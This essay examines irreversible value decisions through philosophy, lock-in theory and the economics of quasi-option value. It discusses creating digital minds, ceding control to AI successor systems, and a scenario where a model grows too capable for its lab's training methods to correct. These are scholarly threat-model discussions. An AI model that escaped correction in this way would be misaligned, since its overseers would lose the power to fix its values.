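# Value decisions that cannot be staged or undone

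## Learning by trial, and the decisions it does not reach

People can try most changes on a small scale first and reverse them if they turn out badly. Some choices about what matters allow neither, such as the choice to create a digital mind, meaning an artificial system that could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new kind of AI system can suffer before it makes thousands of them. It runs one copy for an hour, and in doing so it has already made, once, the choice that the test was meant to inform. If the system feels nothing, the laboratory has only used an hour of computing. If the system does suffer, it has suffered for an hour, and switching it off does not undo that. Switching it off may also be a second wrong, since it would end a being with interests of its own.

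The problem arises even for people who are unsure that digital minds will ever exist. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) allow that some of these minds might be sentient or have other grounds for moral status, and caution against simply applying current human norms to beings that may differ so much from humans.

Whether to create such a being is a value decision, meaning that it depends on what is good or right and not only on facts about how to achieve a goal. At least three other value decisions share the difficulty. One is whether a society should let a species or a culture die out. Another is whether to launch a space probe that builds copies of itself wherever it finds material, each of which travels on and does the same. A third is whether people should cede control to successor systems, which are AI systems that take over decisions people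 or earlier systems used to make.

People usually handle doubt about a decision by staging it, which means carrying it out in small steps and judging each step before taking the next. Staging gives little protection with one-way decisions, which people cannot reverse without unacceptable losses (business writers call them "one-way doors"), although reversibility comes in degrees. Philosophers worked out the case for learning by trial long before capable AI systems existed. It matters for AI now because some researchers want AI systems to support this kind of learning instead of acting on a settled account of what is good.

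### What an AI system should aim at

An alignment target is what a developer tries to get an AI system to pursue or conform to. Definitions differ with the writer's purpose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines it as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the score a system is trained to raise. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) defines it as the distribution of futures that a system aims to create. On that definition, whoever picks one target for all AI systems, or for a single all-powerful one, is in effect picking humanity's future.

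*How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes how developers turn a loose notion such as helpfulness into a detailed specification, and then into training material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a constitution for this purpose, drawing some of its principles from the UN's declaration of human rights and some from Apple's terms of service. Juggins thinks the power lies in deciding who gets to write the specification.

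Targets also differ in whether and how they change after people set them. Juggins calls a target static if people fix it once and leave it. A target is semi-static if people choose once a procedure by which the AI will keep updating its own values. With a fully dynamic target, people stay in meaningful control throughout and can tell the system to stop doing something even when it is convinced that they want it done.

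The best-known semi-static proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which tries to compute what people want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B but hands over A has respected Fred's decision but missed what Yudkowsky calls his volition. The proposal applies this distinction to all of humanity, and to moral questions as well as factual ones. A very powerful AI would work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together", and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. It would also look for moral revulsion that people do not feel yet but predictably would later, and change the rules now in response.

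Calling this a computed final answer is a little unfair. Yudkowsky meant the computation as a way of finding out what arrangement humanity wants, which might turn out to be something else entirely. In his proposal, the AI should also leave options open where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, and its starting design should not already include irreversible steps. Still, the reflection takes place inside a computation, and the people whose reflection it is need not live through it.

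A process-based target does without that shortcut. It is an aim for AI whose content comes from ongoing human reflection and revision rather than from a fixed list of values or a computed final answer. Juggins's fully dynamic targets come close to this, as does the view in *Positive Alignment* (2026), which does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. The paper's evolving target is a messy collection of actors pursuing different goals.

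The process appeals largely because people distrust the computation. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations and not to human flaws, objects that extrapolated volition has only one test of correctness, what humanity would want, and so works only if somebody solves the whole extrapolation problem. That problem has several parts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative question of what the target should be, the epistemic question of what humans in fact want and what actions will lead to, and the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes over time.

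Designs can also contain mistakes that nobody notices. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, the most recently published version of Yudkowsky's idea gave extra influence to anyone who values hurting other people for its own sake, and this went unnoticed for many years. That is a good reason to want a way to correct a target after adopting it. It is weaker evidence for learning by trial, because critics found the flaw by reasoning about the design, without anyone building the system.

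*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes a trade-off between fixing values and leaving them to an open process. Fixed values risk locking in an incorrect morality, where lock-in means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Values that evolve freely may drift until nobody today would recognise them as moral. The essay proposes holding a few fundamental invariants fixed and letting self-correcting machinery revise everything else. Anyone who defends a process-based target needs some such way to tell learning from drift.

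### Values as hypotheses

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes testing a change in norms by how it came about, without first assuming which values are right. If a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to believe the result is progress. She names two routes, the reduction of bias and "experiments in living".

Both belong to a tradition that includes the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, Dewey treated a value judgment as a hypothesis that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences and that one will value them. People test the hypothesis by acting on it. Someone who loves ice cream but cannot digest lactose learns from the stomach ache and, after looking at the alternatives, may switch to a lactose-free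 kind. The person now wants something slightly different, so the trial has revised the end as well as the means. On this view, argument can make a value judgment plausible, but only living by it can confirm it, and only provisionally, because circumstances change and nobody knows the results of trials that nobody ran.

Dewey also refused to turn the method into a fixed standard, such as whatever people would want once all inquiry was over. He thought that inquiry has no end, and that wanting to skip to its end means wanting to skip human life, in which learning is one of the goods. Yudkowsky comes close to this view. He doubts that a grand unifying moral theory is waiting to be found, and expects that people will have to reach the answer by making the decision. He wants the AI to extrapolate that gradual work, but he and Dewey disagree about whether a machine can do it on people's behalf.

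Karl Popper applied this idea to politics as what he called piecemeal social engineering. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes it, reformers take on a concrete problem such as unemployment, change one institution at a time, watch the effects and keep adjusting. Popper favored small reforms partly because planners who change many institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which effect, and so learn little even from a failure.

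### The argument and its four premises

Together these ideas give an argument for adopting new moral conclusions step by step, without first being certain of them. It rests on four premises:

1. Our present values are partly mistaken.
2. A small trial reveals the mistake.
3. People can undo the trial at bearable cost.
4. Those who judge the result keep the power and the judgement to correct it.

If all four hold, a single step can at worst cause a limited harm that people notice and correct, so a society can accept the risk of acting on moral conclusions it only half trusts.

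The evidence that present values are partly mistaken comes from history. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks whether his own generation will look like barbarians a few years on. He suggests practices that might horrify later people, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. History makes it likely that some such practice exists, but doesn't show which one. A proposed improvement may also turn out to be a mistake, which is why the argument depends on trials and is not simply a case for change.

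Anderson's main example of trials revealing mistakes is the end of slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after emancipation. Freed people fought over the terms, and in every case their participation led to more freedom than the a priori moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have produced. It also partly corrected racist perceptions of black people. People therefore learned from these trials what argument had missed. But the trials involved whole societies, far more than Popper's one institution at a time, and much of the learning came from conflict, in which the people affected insisted on a say in what counted as success.

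Whether people can undo a trial depends on the harm it has done by the time they judge it. When Popper wrote his main political works in the 1940s, he regarded the Soviet experiments, or at least the early ones, as piecemeal planning. The wider world did not yet know their full horrors. The collectivisation of Soviet agriculture led to some ten million deaths, which no government could reverse by giving land back to farmers. Calling a reform piecemeal therefore does not make it reversible, and Popper could misapply his own distinction.

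The premise about the judges requires both sound judgement and the power to act on it, and judgement can fail while the power remains. Popper cared mostly about power. He valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and he had no great faith in the wisdom of majorities. Dewey observed that people grow attached to their habits and that prevailing ideologies present current customs as right. A society might therefore come to approve of an arrangement largely because it has lived under it, and such approval would be poor evidence that the trial went well. Deliberate manipulation is a further risk. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* warns that a human or an AI could use money, rhetoric or hacking to distort an alignment target that lacks protection against them.

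People can also lose the power to correct their decisions without deciding to give it up. Juggins describes a laboratory that chooses its target again for each new model, so it can revise every choice at the next round. Then one model becomes so capable that the laboratory's training methods no longer work on it. The last target becomes permanent, though nobody chose it with that in mind.

### Where the four cases fail

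Each of the four cases breaks at least one premise. Even the smallest trial of a digital mind creates a subject, so no smaller step could reveal the mistake beforehand, and nobody can undo the trial. After an extinction, people can see that they were wrong but cannot undo it. A self-replicating probe multiplies out of reach after launch, so its builders could neither learn from a small trial nor call it back. When people cede control, those who would have judged the result lose the power to correct it.

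How completely it does so depends on the terms. In reply to the worry that handoff (the transfer of strategic decisions to AI systems) would disenfranchise humans, the research organisation Forethought suggests, among other things, a compromise in which humans keep nearby resources and stay in the loop on the decisions they care about most.

Suppose an AI system has a process-based target and serves human reflection as it goes along. It is corrected when people live with a result, dislike it and change it, but for decisions that cannot be staged or undone, that sequence fails at some step. The system may need separate rules for these decisions, or the process itself may be able to handle them, perhaps through what some call a long reflection, a period in which humanity settles its values before taking irreversible steps. It is also unclear how much of what matters depends on such decisions.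 They could be a few exceptions to a method that works nearly everywhere, or they could be typical of the decisions that shape the long run.

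## Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

How common such decisions are depends on what counts as irreversible. In the most literal sense, any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. Time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), so a person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those working hours for good. A couple who marry and later divorce will still have been married. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can use that oil during that time.

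Permanence alone doesn't make a change matter either. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but rarely calls for special care. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, give education as an example of an irreversible change for the better. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two narrower things in mind.

### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

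One kind of irreversibility is the loss of future flexibility. If people expect to learn something relevant later, keeping a choice open has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. A decision that closes off options now gives up that value, and the loss is easy to overlook. An investor may hold on to land with gold in it even though mining would lose money today, because the cost of mining might fall. Ordinary purchases also reduce flexibility, since an office that buys computers usually cannot resell them for what it paid.

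The other kind of irreversibility is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. People who mourn a lost species of tiger mean that no other good or sum of money is the same sort of thing. Sunstein distinguishes this from infinite value. People will pay only a certain amount to protect a beach, yet they don't regard the beach as interchangeable with the money.

A decision can reduce flexibility without destroying anything unique, and it can destroy something unique without reducing any flexibility that matters. A factory that buys specialised machinery gives up flexibility but destroys nothing unique. If a village floods its ancestral graveyard to make a reservoir, knowing that nothing it could later learn would change its mind, it loses something irreplaceable but no flexibility that it would ever have used. The two concerns also lead to different practical advice. Concern for flexibility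 supports paying a premium to keep options open, though it can also weigh against reducing emissions, since the money spent on that cannot be recovered. Concern for uniqueness does not imply any particular price and only rules out treating the loss as one more cost.

For value decisions, flexibility is a more useful idea than uniqueness, because what counts as unique depends on what people already value. For example, someone in 1850 who valued whales only for lamp oil could have regarded kerosene as a complete replacement. A society that protected only what it now considers irreplaceable would not protect things it had yet to learn to value. Keeping options open protects some of those things, provided that people expect their values to improve as well as their factual knowledge.

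### Six dimensions

Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles in which the idea played a substantial part and found a definition in only about a quarter. Some articles used "irreversible" for changes that can never be undone, such as extinction, while others used it for changes that can't be undone on a timescale that matters to people.

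Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost. Value decisions need a longer list, because some of the obstacles lie in the people who would have to do the reversing:

1. Physical possibility is whether any process could bring back the earlier state.
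2. Cost is what people would have to give up to bring it back.
3. Time is how long that would take, compared with the period people care about.
4. Completeness is how much of what was lost would return.
5. Power is who could order the reversal and carry it out.
6. Will is whether those people would still want to.

High scores on five of these do not make up for failure on the sixth. For example, a reversal that is possible, cheap, quick and complete will still not happen if nobody with the power to order it wants to.

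It is easy to underestimate how hard a change is to reverse, because removing a cause may not remove its effect. Some ecosystems stay degraded when the pressure on them falls back to its old level and recover only if it falls much further, which ecologists call hysteresis. Whether a change counts as permanent also depends on the time horizon. According to Buhr and colleagues, two of the most influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that will reverse itself in 500 years is permanent on the political horizon but temporary on the ethical one, and the choice between them is not a question of physics.

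Pols and Romijn argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for* someone, because parties differ in their power to undo it. A farming community may be unable to restore its eroded soil although its national government could. One harm can also make others harder to undo. After a serious financial setback, the same community may be unable to afford repairs it could have paid for a year earlier.

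People can lack the will to reverse a decision for mundane reasons. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on whether courts should halt projects that officials approved without the required environmental study. Breyer thought officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, partly because of a deep-rooted reluctance to destroy what people have built. So a late study may change nothing, even if its conclusions are right.

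Whether a loss can be undone depends partly on whether the people affected accept a replacement. If a building's plans survive, a city can demolish it and put up an identical one within a few years at a known price, and for a car park that is enough. In Pols and Romijn's example, someone who breaks a friend's snail tongs and buys new ones has replaced everything the friend cared about. They contrast this with sacred groves, ancestral graves and works of art, for which a community may accept no replacement. Some communities do accept new materials. Carpenters rebuild the Ise shrine in Japan about every twenty years, and worshippers regard it as the same shrine. Demolishing an old parish church could therefore be irreversible for the parishioners and reversible for the planning office, even if they agree on every physical fact. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that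 outsiders may never know whether a restoration is enough.

An AI system under a rule to treat irreversible decisions differently could not identify all of them from physical facts and prices. It would also need information about what the people affected regard as a replacement for what is lost, and some of them will disagree.

### Staging is not the same as undoing

Undoing a decision means restoring what it changed. People can stage some decisions but not undo them, undo others but not stage them, and do both or neither with the rest.

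| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can be staged** | Banning cages for laying hens, one region at a time | Felling an ancient forest, one parcel at a time |
| **Cannot be staged** | Abolishing a monarchy | Launching a self-replicating probe |

Staging can limit the harm of a decision that nobody can reverse. A council that regrets the loss of the first parcel of forest can spare the rest, because the harm grows with the number of parcels. Staging helps much less if the first step already contains the whole wrong, as creating a digital mind that suffers might. Abolishing a monarchy is the opposite case. It cannot be staged, because a country either has a monarch or does not, but it can be partly reversed. England abolished its monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660, though nobody could bring back the king whom Parliament's side had executed.

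Publishing information is harder to classify. Deleting every copy is physically possible, but nobody can find them all, and anyone who has one can share it. Whether this matters depends on what the secrecy was for. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which restores the protection although the old password stays public. A published method of making a dangerous virus has no such remedy. Publishing it destroys nothing unique, but it does destroy flexibility, because an author who withholds the method can still publish it later but cannot undo publication. An author can partly stage publication by first showing the work to a few trusted readers, though any of them might leak it.

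### Lock-in and path-dependence

Lock-in concerns how the long run will turn out, and it can hold even where any single decision would be easy to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the usual definition (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards the uncertainty is significantly smaller and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that set.

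In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, yet some of the cases he worries about most involve rulers who could change their society at any time and never choose to. *What is lock-in* quotes a definition of lock-in as whatever is very likely to persist, but it is unclear what counts as persisting. A world stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, for example, is always changing. Similarly, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its form of government might then change beyond recognition, but which country had become dominant could still matter greatly for the long run.

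MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily not have occurred, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

The condition that things could have gone otherwise rules out some apparent cases of lock-in. Suppose astronomers discover a comet that nothing can deflect. If "uncertainty" means what people are unsure of, the discovery locks in the collision, although it changed nothing. There is no path-dependence, because no alternative path existed. Similarly, a laboratory that announces a discovery six months before a rival would have cannot take it back, but may leave the long run as it was. An act can be irreversible without being path-dependent, and MacAskill's complacent rulers show that the converse is also possible.

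### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to hold power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will hold it for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The scope of what is locked in can also grow. A group might first protect only its position and later particular laws, or the world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more.

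Suppose, for illustration, that the regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling in each term. If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, ten terms add up to 10,230 years, and the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. If every term lasted ten years, the regime would have to survive 1,023 terms to last as long, and its chance of doing so would be about one in 30,000. Even with doubling terms, a constant risk per term would eventually bring the regime down, so strictly indefinite rule would also require the risk to shrink from term to term.

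The weak point is the assumption that a regime can use each term in power to secure a longer one. No regime has yet had a series of terms, each twice as long as the last. MacAskill's nearest example is the American constitution, whose liberal values have lasted some 250 years in modified form. Many rulers have sought permanent control. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people. The sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But past rulers died, could not fix the values of their successors, and lost wars to outsiders. MacAskill's case depends on technology removing those limits, for instance through AI systems that enforce a constitution or through much longer lives. He thinks this could happen soon enough for this century to settle a good part of the long run.

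That example also shows that people sometimes give up flexibility on purpose. Sunstein compares constitutions to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens, and calls the benefit precommitment value. Escape velocity is a problem because the people who impose the constraint may not be the ones who judge it. Each extension is a small step, as staging recommends, but those who judge the fourth step have less power to refuse it than those who judged the first.

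### Decisions that change the judge

Some decisions can still be reversed, but they remove people's wish to reverse them. The philosopher L. A. Paul has described a version of this in individual lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and a more fanciful one is becoming a vampire. People facing such a choice must make it using preferences that the experience will change.

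Critics have mostly attacked the claim about knowledge. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that people can imagine parenthood beforehand, and that even if they couldn't, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others say about its value. Someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already has some idea of it. Paul replies that for such a person the transformation may have happened earlier. This dispute doesn't resolve the problem of changing preferences, because even a perfect forecast of how one will feel afterwards doesn't settle whether to decide by the old preferences or the new ones.

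Taking small steps does not avoid the problem, because the person judging each later step already differs slightly from the one who took the first. Paul's example is love. A smile, a coffee and a dinner each change almost nothing, yet after some decades the person looking back has different projects and sees the world differently.

The change is more drastic if people can choose the preferences of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. A dictator in such a world would need no secret police, since the population would sincerely endorse the regime. Even without a dictator, a well-meaning generation could entrench its moral views by giving them to its successors. People might also entrench their own values, for example by adopting both a wish to obey a religious teacher and a wish to keep that wish.

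Even if these later people approve of the decision, their approval may not show that it was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines an everyday version of this inference. Someone who expects to be glad tomorrow that they worked tonight seems to have a good reason to work. The same reasoning seems to give a fourteen-year-old girl a good reason to conceive a child now, since she will love the child and be glad that it exists. Neither her love nor her gladness would be a mistake. But she would probably be just as glad to have waited, so the reasoning supports both choices and must go wrong somewhere.

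Harman states a principle that might lie behind it, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if I reasonably expect that I will reasonably prefer something later, and that I will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge value, I should prefer it now. The condition about judging value is the difficult one for a society that designs its successors, because the two sides would dispute whether the new beings judge better or worse than their makers.

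Approval of a choice is evidence that it was right only if approval was more likely to follow a right choice than a wrong one. Beings built to approve would approve in either case, so their approval is no evidence. Parents' gladness about having their child is weak evidence because most would have loved any child they had. The same test applies to people's reluctance before a change, which may come from attachment to what they happen to have.

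If beings designed to be content object anyway, their objection deserves more weight than any amount of their praise, because their design does not easily explain it. MacAskill borrows an idea from the physicist Max Planck, who suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, it needs newcomers whose makers have not shaped their moral views too strongly.

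## What waiting is worth

A society that delays an irreversible decision gives up the benefits the decision would have brought in the meantime. To judge whether the delay is worthwhile, it needs to estimate the value of what it expects to learn by waiting. Economists worked out how to make such estimates in the 1970s, for decisions about wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could develop but not restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers show that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. These planners leave out the value of keeping their options open. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and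 the concept of option value*, worked out how this value relates to the value of information.

### The derivation

Take a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. There are two periods, and development is permanent. The derivation needs five symbols:

- w is the benefit this period of leaving the land wild.
- d is the benefit this period of developing it.
- W is the benefit next period if the land is wild then.
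- D is the benefit next period if someone has developed it by then.
- E( ) is an expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The planner knows w and d but is unsure about W and D. Developing now is worth

d + E(D).

If she waits but will learn nothing, she can only compare averages. Waiting is then worth

w + max(E(W), E(D)),

where max picks the larger of two numbers. If she waits and finds out W and D before choosing, she gets the better of the two whatever they turn out to be. Seen from today, that is worth

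w + E(max(W, D)).

Quasi-option value is what learning adds to waiting:

quasi-option value = E(max(W, D)) − max(E(W), E(D)).

The value of waiting cannot be negative. In every possible outcome, the better of W and D is at least as large as each of them, so its average is at least as large as either average. The value is zero if the same use of the land turns out best in every outcome, because then no news could change the choice. Graham-Tomasi (1985) points out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* that the prospect of learning shouldn't affect a decision that nobody could discover to be wrong.

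Suppose developed land is now expected to be worth at least as much next period as wild land. A planner who ignored learning would then develop whenever d exceeded w, while one who took it into account would develop now only if d exceeded w by more than the quasi-option value.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, analyzed a partly hypothetical case of a wild perennial relative of corn found in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce corn that grows back every year. They put the chance that preservation would yield any benefit at only one in four, and their expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value still came to $328 million, so the current benefits of development had to exceed those of preservation by that much to justify going ahead.

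The OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions that must all hold: uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning. Without uncertainty, W and D equal their averages and the difference vanishes. Without learning, the planner can only compare averages. If development were reversible, a planner could develop the land and change it back when the news came. She would benefit from the news whether or not she had waited, so the news would give her no reason to wait.

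Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not she develops the land. That is reasonable for wild plants, since people discover their uses by research, not by clearing their habitat. It is much less reasonable when people learn by trial. If Dewey was right that only living by a value can confirm it, a society that waits may learn little, and waiting will be worth no more than it is in the formula without learning. Waiting helps with one-way decisions only as far as people can learn in other ways, such as by argument, research or watching what happens to others.

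### A worked example

Suppose a society can take an irreversible step. The step pays +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4, so acting now has an expected value of 60 − 48 = 12. Never acting is worth 0. Waiting one period shrinks both payoffs by a tenth, to +90 and −108. This reduction represents the losses from delay, such as benefits that people miss in the meantime or, for space settlement, resources that drift out of reach.

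If the society learns nothing while it waits, it will act next period anyway, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If it learns for certain which payoff it faces, it will act only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. The quasi-option value is 54 − 10.8 = 43.2, which equals the expected loss it avoids by learning (0.4 × 108).

Waiting can be the better choice even if the society is unlikely to learn the truth. If p is its chance of learning it, waiting is worth 10.8 + 43.2p, which is more than 12 once p exceeds about 3 per cent. The society might also lose the option while it waits, perhaps because somebody else settles the matter, and end up with 0. If it would otherwise be certain to learn the truth, waiting is still better unless the chance of losing the option exceeds about 78 per cent.

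These margins look generous partly because each calculation sets the other risk at its most favourable value. With a 10 per cent chance of learning, waiting is worth about 15.1, and a 21 per cent chance of losing the option makes acting now better. The margins also depend on the society being close to undecided at the start. If the good outcome had probability 0.9, acting now would be worth 78 and waiting with full learning 81, and waiting would be better only if the chance of learning exceeded 72 per cent. People who are sure of themselves therefore see little reason to wait. In a 2017 post on strategy for the effective altruism movement, Garfinkel and a co-author warn that overconfidence can lead people to underrate reversibility for this reason.

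### The option to invest

Investors face a similar choice. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Their option value is the investor's expected payoff when free to invest now or later, minus the expected payoff when the choice is now or never. In the example, that is 54 − 12 = 42, slightly less than the quasi-option value.

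Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value are the same. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found an error in his proof and showed that the Dixit–Pindyck value also includes the effect of postponement alone. Here, postponement without learning lowers the value by 1.2, from 12 to 10.8, so the quasi-option value is 43.2 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 42. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if one waits, and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the net value of waiting if one will learn.

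A positive Dixit–Pindyck value means that waiting is best, but a positive quasi-option value does not. Suppose the chance of the good outcome is 0.9 and delay halves every payoff. Learning is still worth 6 to a society that waits, so the quasi-option value is positive, but waiting is worth 45 in total and acting now is worth 78.

The few estimates of quasi-option value in real decisions disagree about how large it is. The OECD reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found it much less important for Costa Rican forests than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed only 158 people about improving the water in one lake, Clear Lake in Iowa. The cost of committing now, without another year to learn, came to more than 75 per cent of what people would pay on average. Neither result is much help in judging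 decisions on the scale of creating digital minds.

### When the effect weakens or reverses

Waiting can close off options too, though the case for waiting assumes that only acting does. A government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but the warming that happens while it waits may also be permanent. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), Fisher and Hanemann modelled a case in which failing to act does the irreversible damage. If an authority controls pollution in a lake now and later learns that people care little about the lake, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits and the lake collapses, it cannot restore the lake when it learns that people cared a great deal. In this case, the prospect of learning more favours acting at once. In general, the planner has to compare the value of later information after acting with its value after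 not acting, and either can be greater.

Many value decisions have this form. A government that postpones deciding whether to save a dying species may in effect decide against saving it, because the species could die out in the meantime. Sometimes nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, and people may then turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before harm is proven.

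The effect can also reverse when the first step can be of any size. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares choices by people who face the same uncertainty but expect more or less information before their next decision. If the choice is all or nothing, better information always counts against the irreversible option. Otherwise the answer depends on the shape of a function. Let x be the size of the first step, and let J(x, ξ) be the best expected payoff available to someone who chose x and now holds beliefs ξ, a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. Let J′ be the rate at which J changes as x grows. Epstein proved three things:

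- If J′ is convex in ξ, so that its value at an average of two beliefs is never above the average of its values at each, then more information makes the best first step larger or leaves it unchanged.
- If J′ is concave, the reverse of convex, then more information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If J′ is neither, more information can push the first step in either direction.

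When a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved, J′ is convex, so she leaves more of it if she expects to learn more. The effect on saving is less clear. Someone who expects to learn the return on savings has a reason to save more, because money spent today can't be used to act on that knowledge. But the same knowledge makes the future look better, which is a reason to spend more now. Epstein finds that the result depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. Expecting to learn more makes people save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and the two reasons cancel at exactly 1.

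Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have made too much of such exceptions. They show that some conditions other economists had called necessary for the irreversibility effect are only sufficient, so the effect can survive without them. They regard the real exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. In their later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they accept that the effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, that unwillingness is the same as high risk aversion. Economists commonly assume risk aversion above 1, so the exception may not be so special.

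Something similar could happen between generations. People who expect wiser successors have a reason to leave them more choices, but they may also feel free to take larger risks now because they expect those successors to deal with the results.

### Learning about values

So far the planner has been learning facts while her values stayed the same, but the arithmetic also works if the uncertainty is moral. The 0.6 could be a society's confidence in a moral view on which the step is worth +100, and the 0.4 its confidence in a view on which the step is worth −120. This assumes people can measure the stakes of rival moral views on one scale, which philosophers dispute.

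*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives an option value from uncertainty about future preferences. Fisher and Hanemann likewise treat the discovery that later generations value an ecosystem highly as information. But a change in what people want is not by itself evidence about what is good. If later generations stop caring about whales, a planner who only wants to satisfy preferences has learned something useful, but one who wonders whether whales matter may have learned only that tastes changed.

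A period of reflection, like approval after the fact, teaches a society something only if people are more likely to endorse a right step than a wrong one. That is plausibly the case when people discover that a moral view rested on a factual mistake, that it contradicts something they are surer of, or that they held it because nobody had asked those it harmed. Propaganda can also change people's minds, but it doesn't make them more likely to endorse the right step.

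In the example, let a be the chance that later people endorse the step if it is right, and b the chance that they endorse it if it is wrong. If they take the step when they endorse it and otherwise drop it, waiting is worth 54a − 43.2b, compared with 12 for acting now.

| Chance of endorsement if right (a) | Chance of endorsement if wrong (b) | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 54 |
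| 90% | 30% | 35.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 14.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 9.7 |
| 60% | 90% | −6.5 |

Waiting is slightly better than acting now even if later people would endorse a wrong step 80 per cent of the time. But if their endorsement does not depend on whether the step is right, waiting is worse than acting now, and if their judgement has been corrupted, it is worse than giving up the idea. The theorem that information never hurts applies to one person who interprets the information correctly and whose aims stay the same. A society that leaves a decision to its descendants can't count on either condition.

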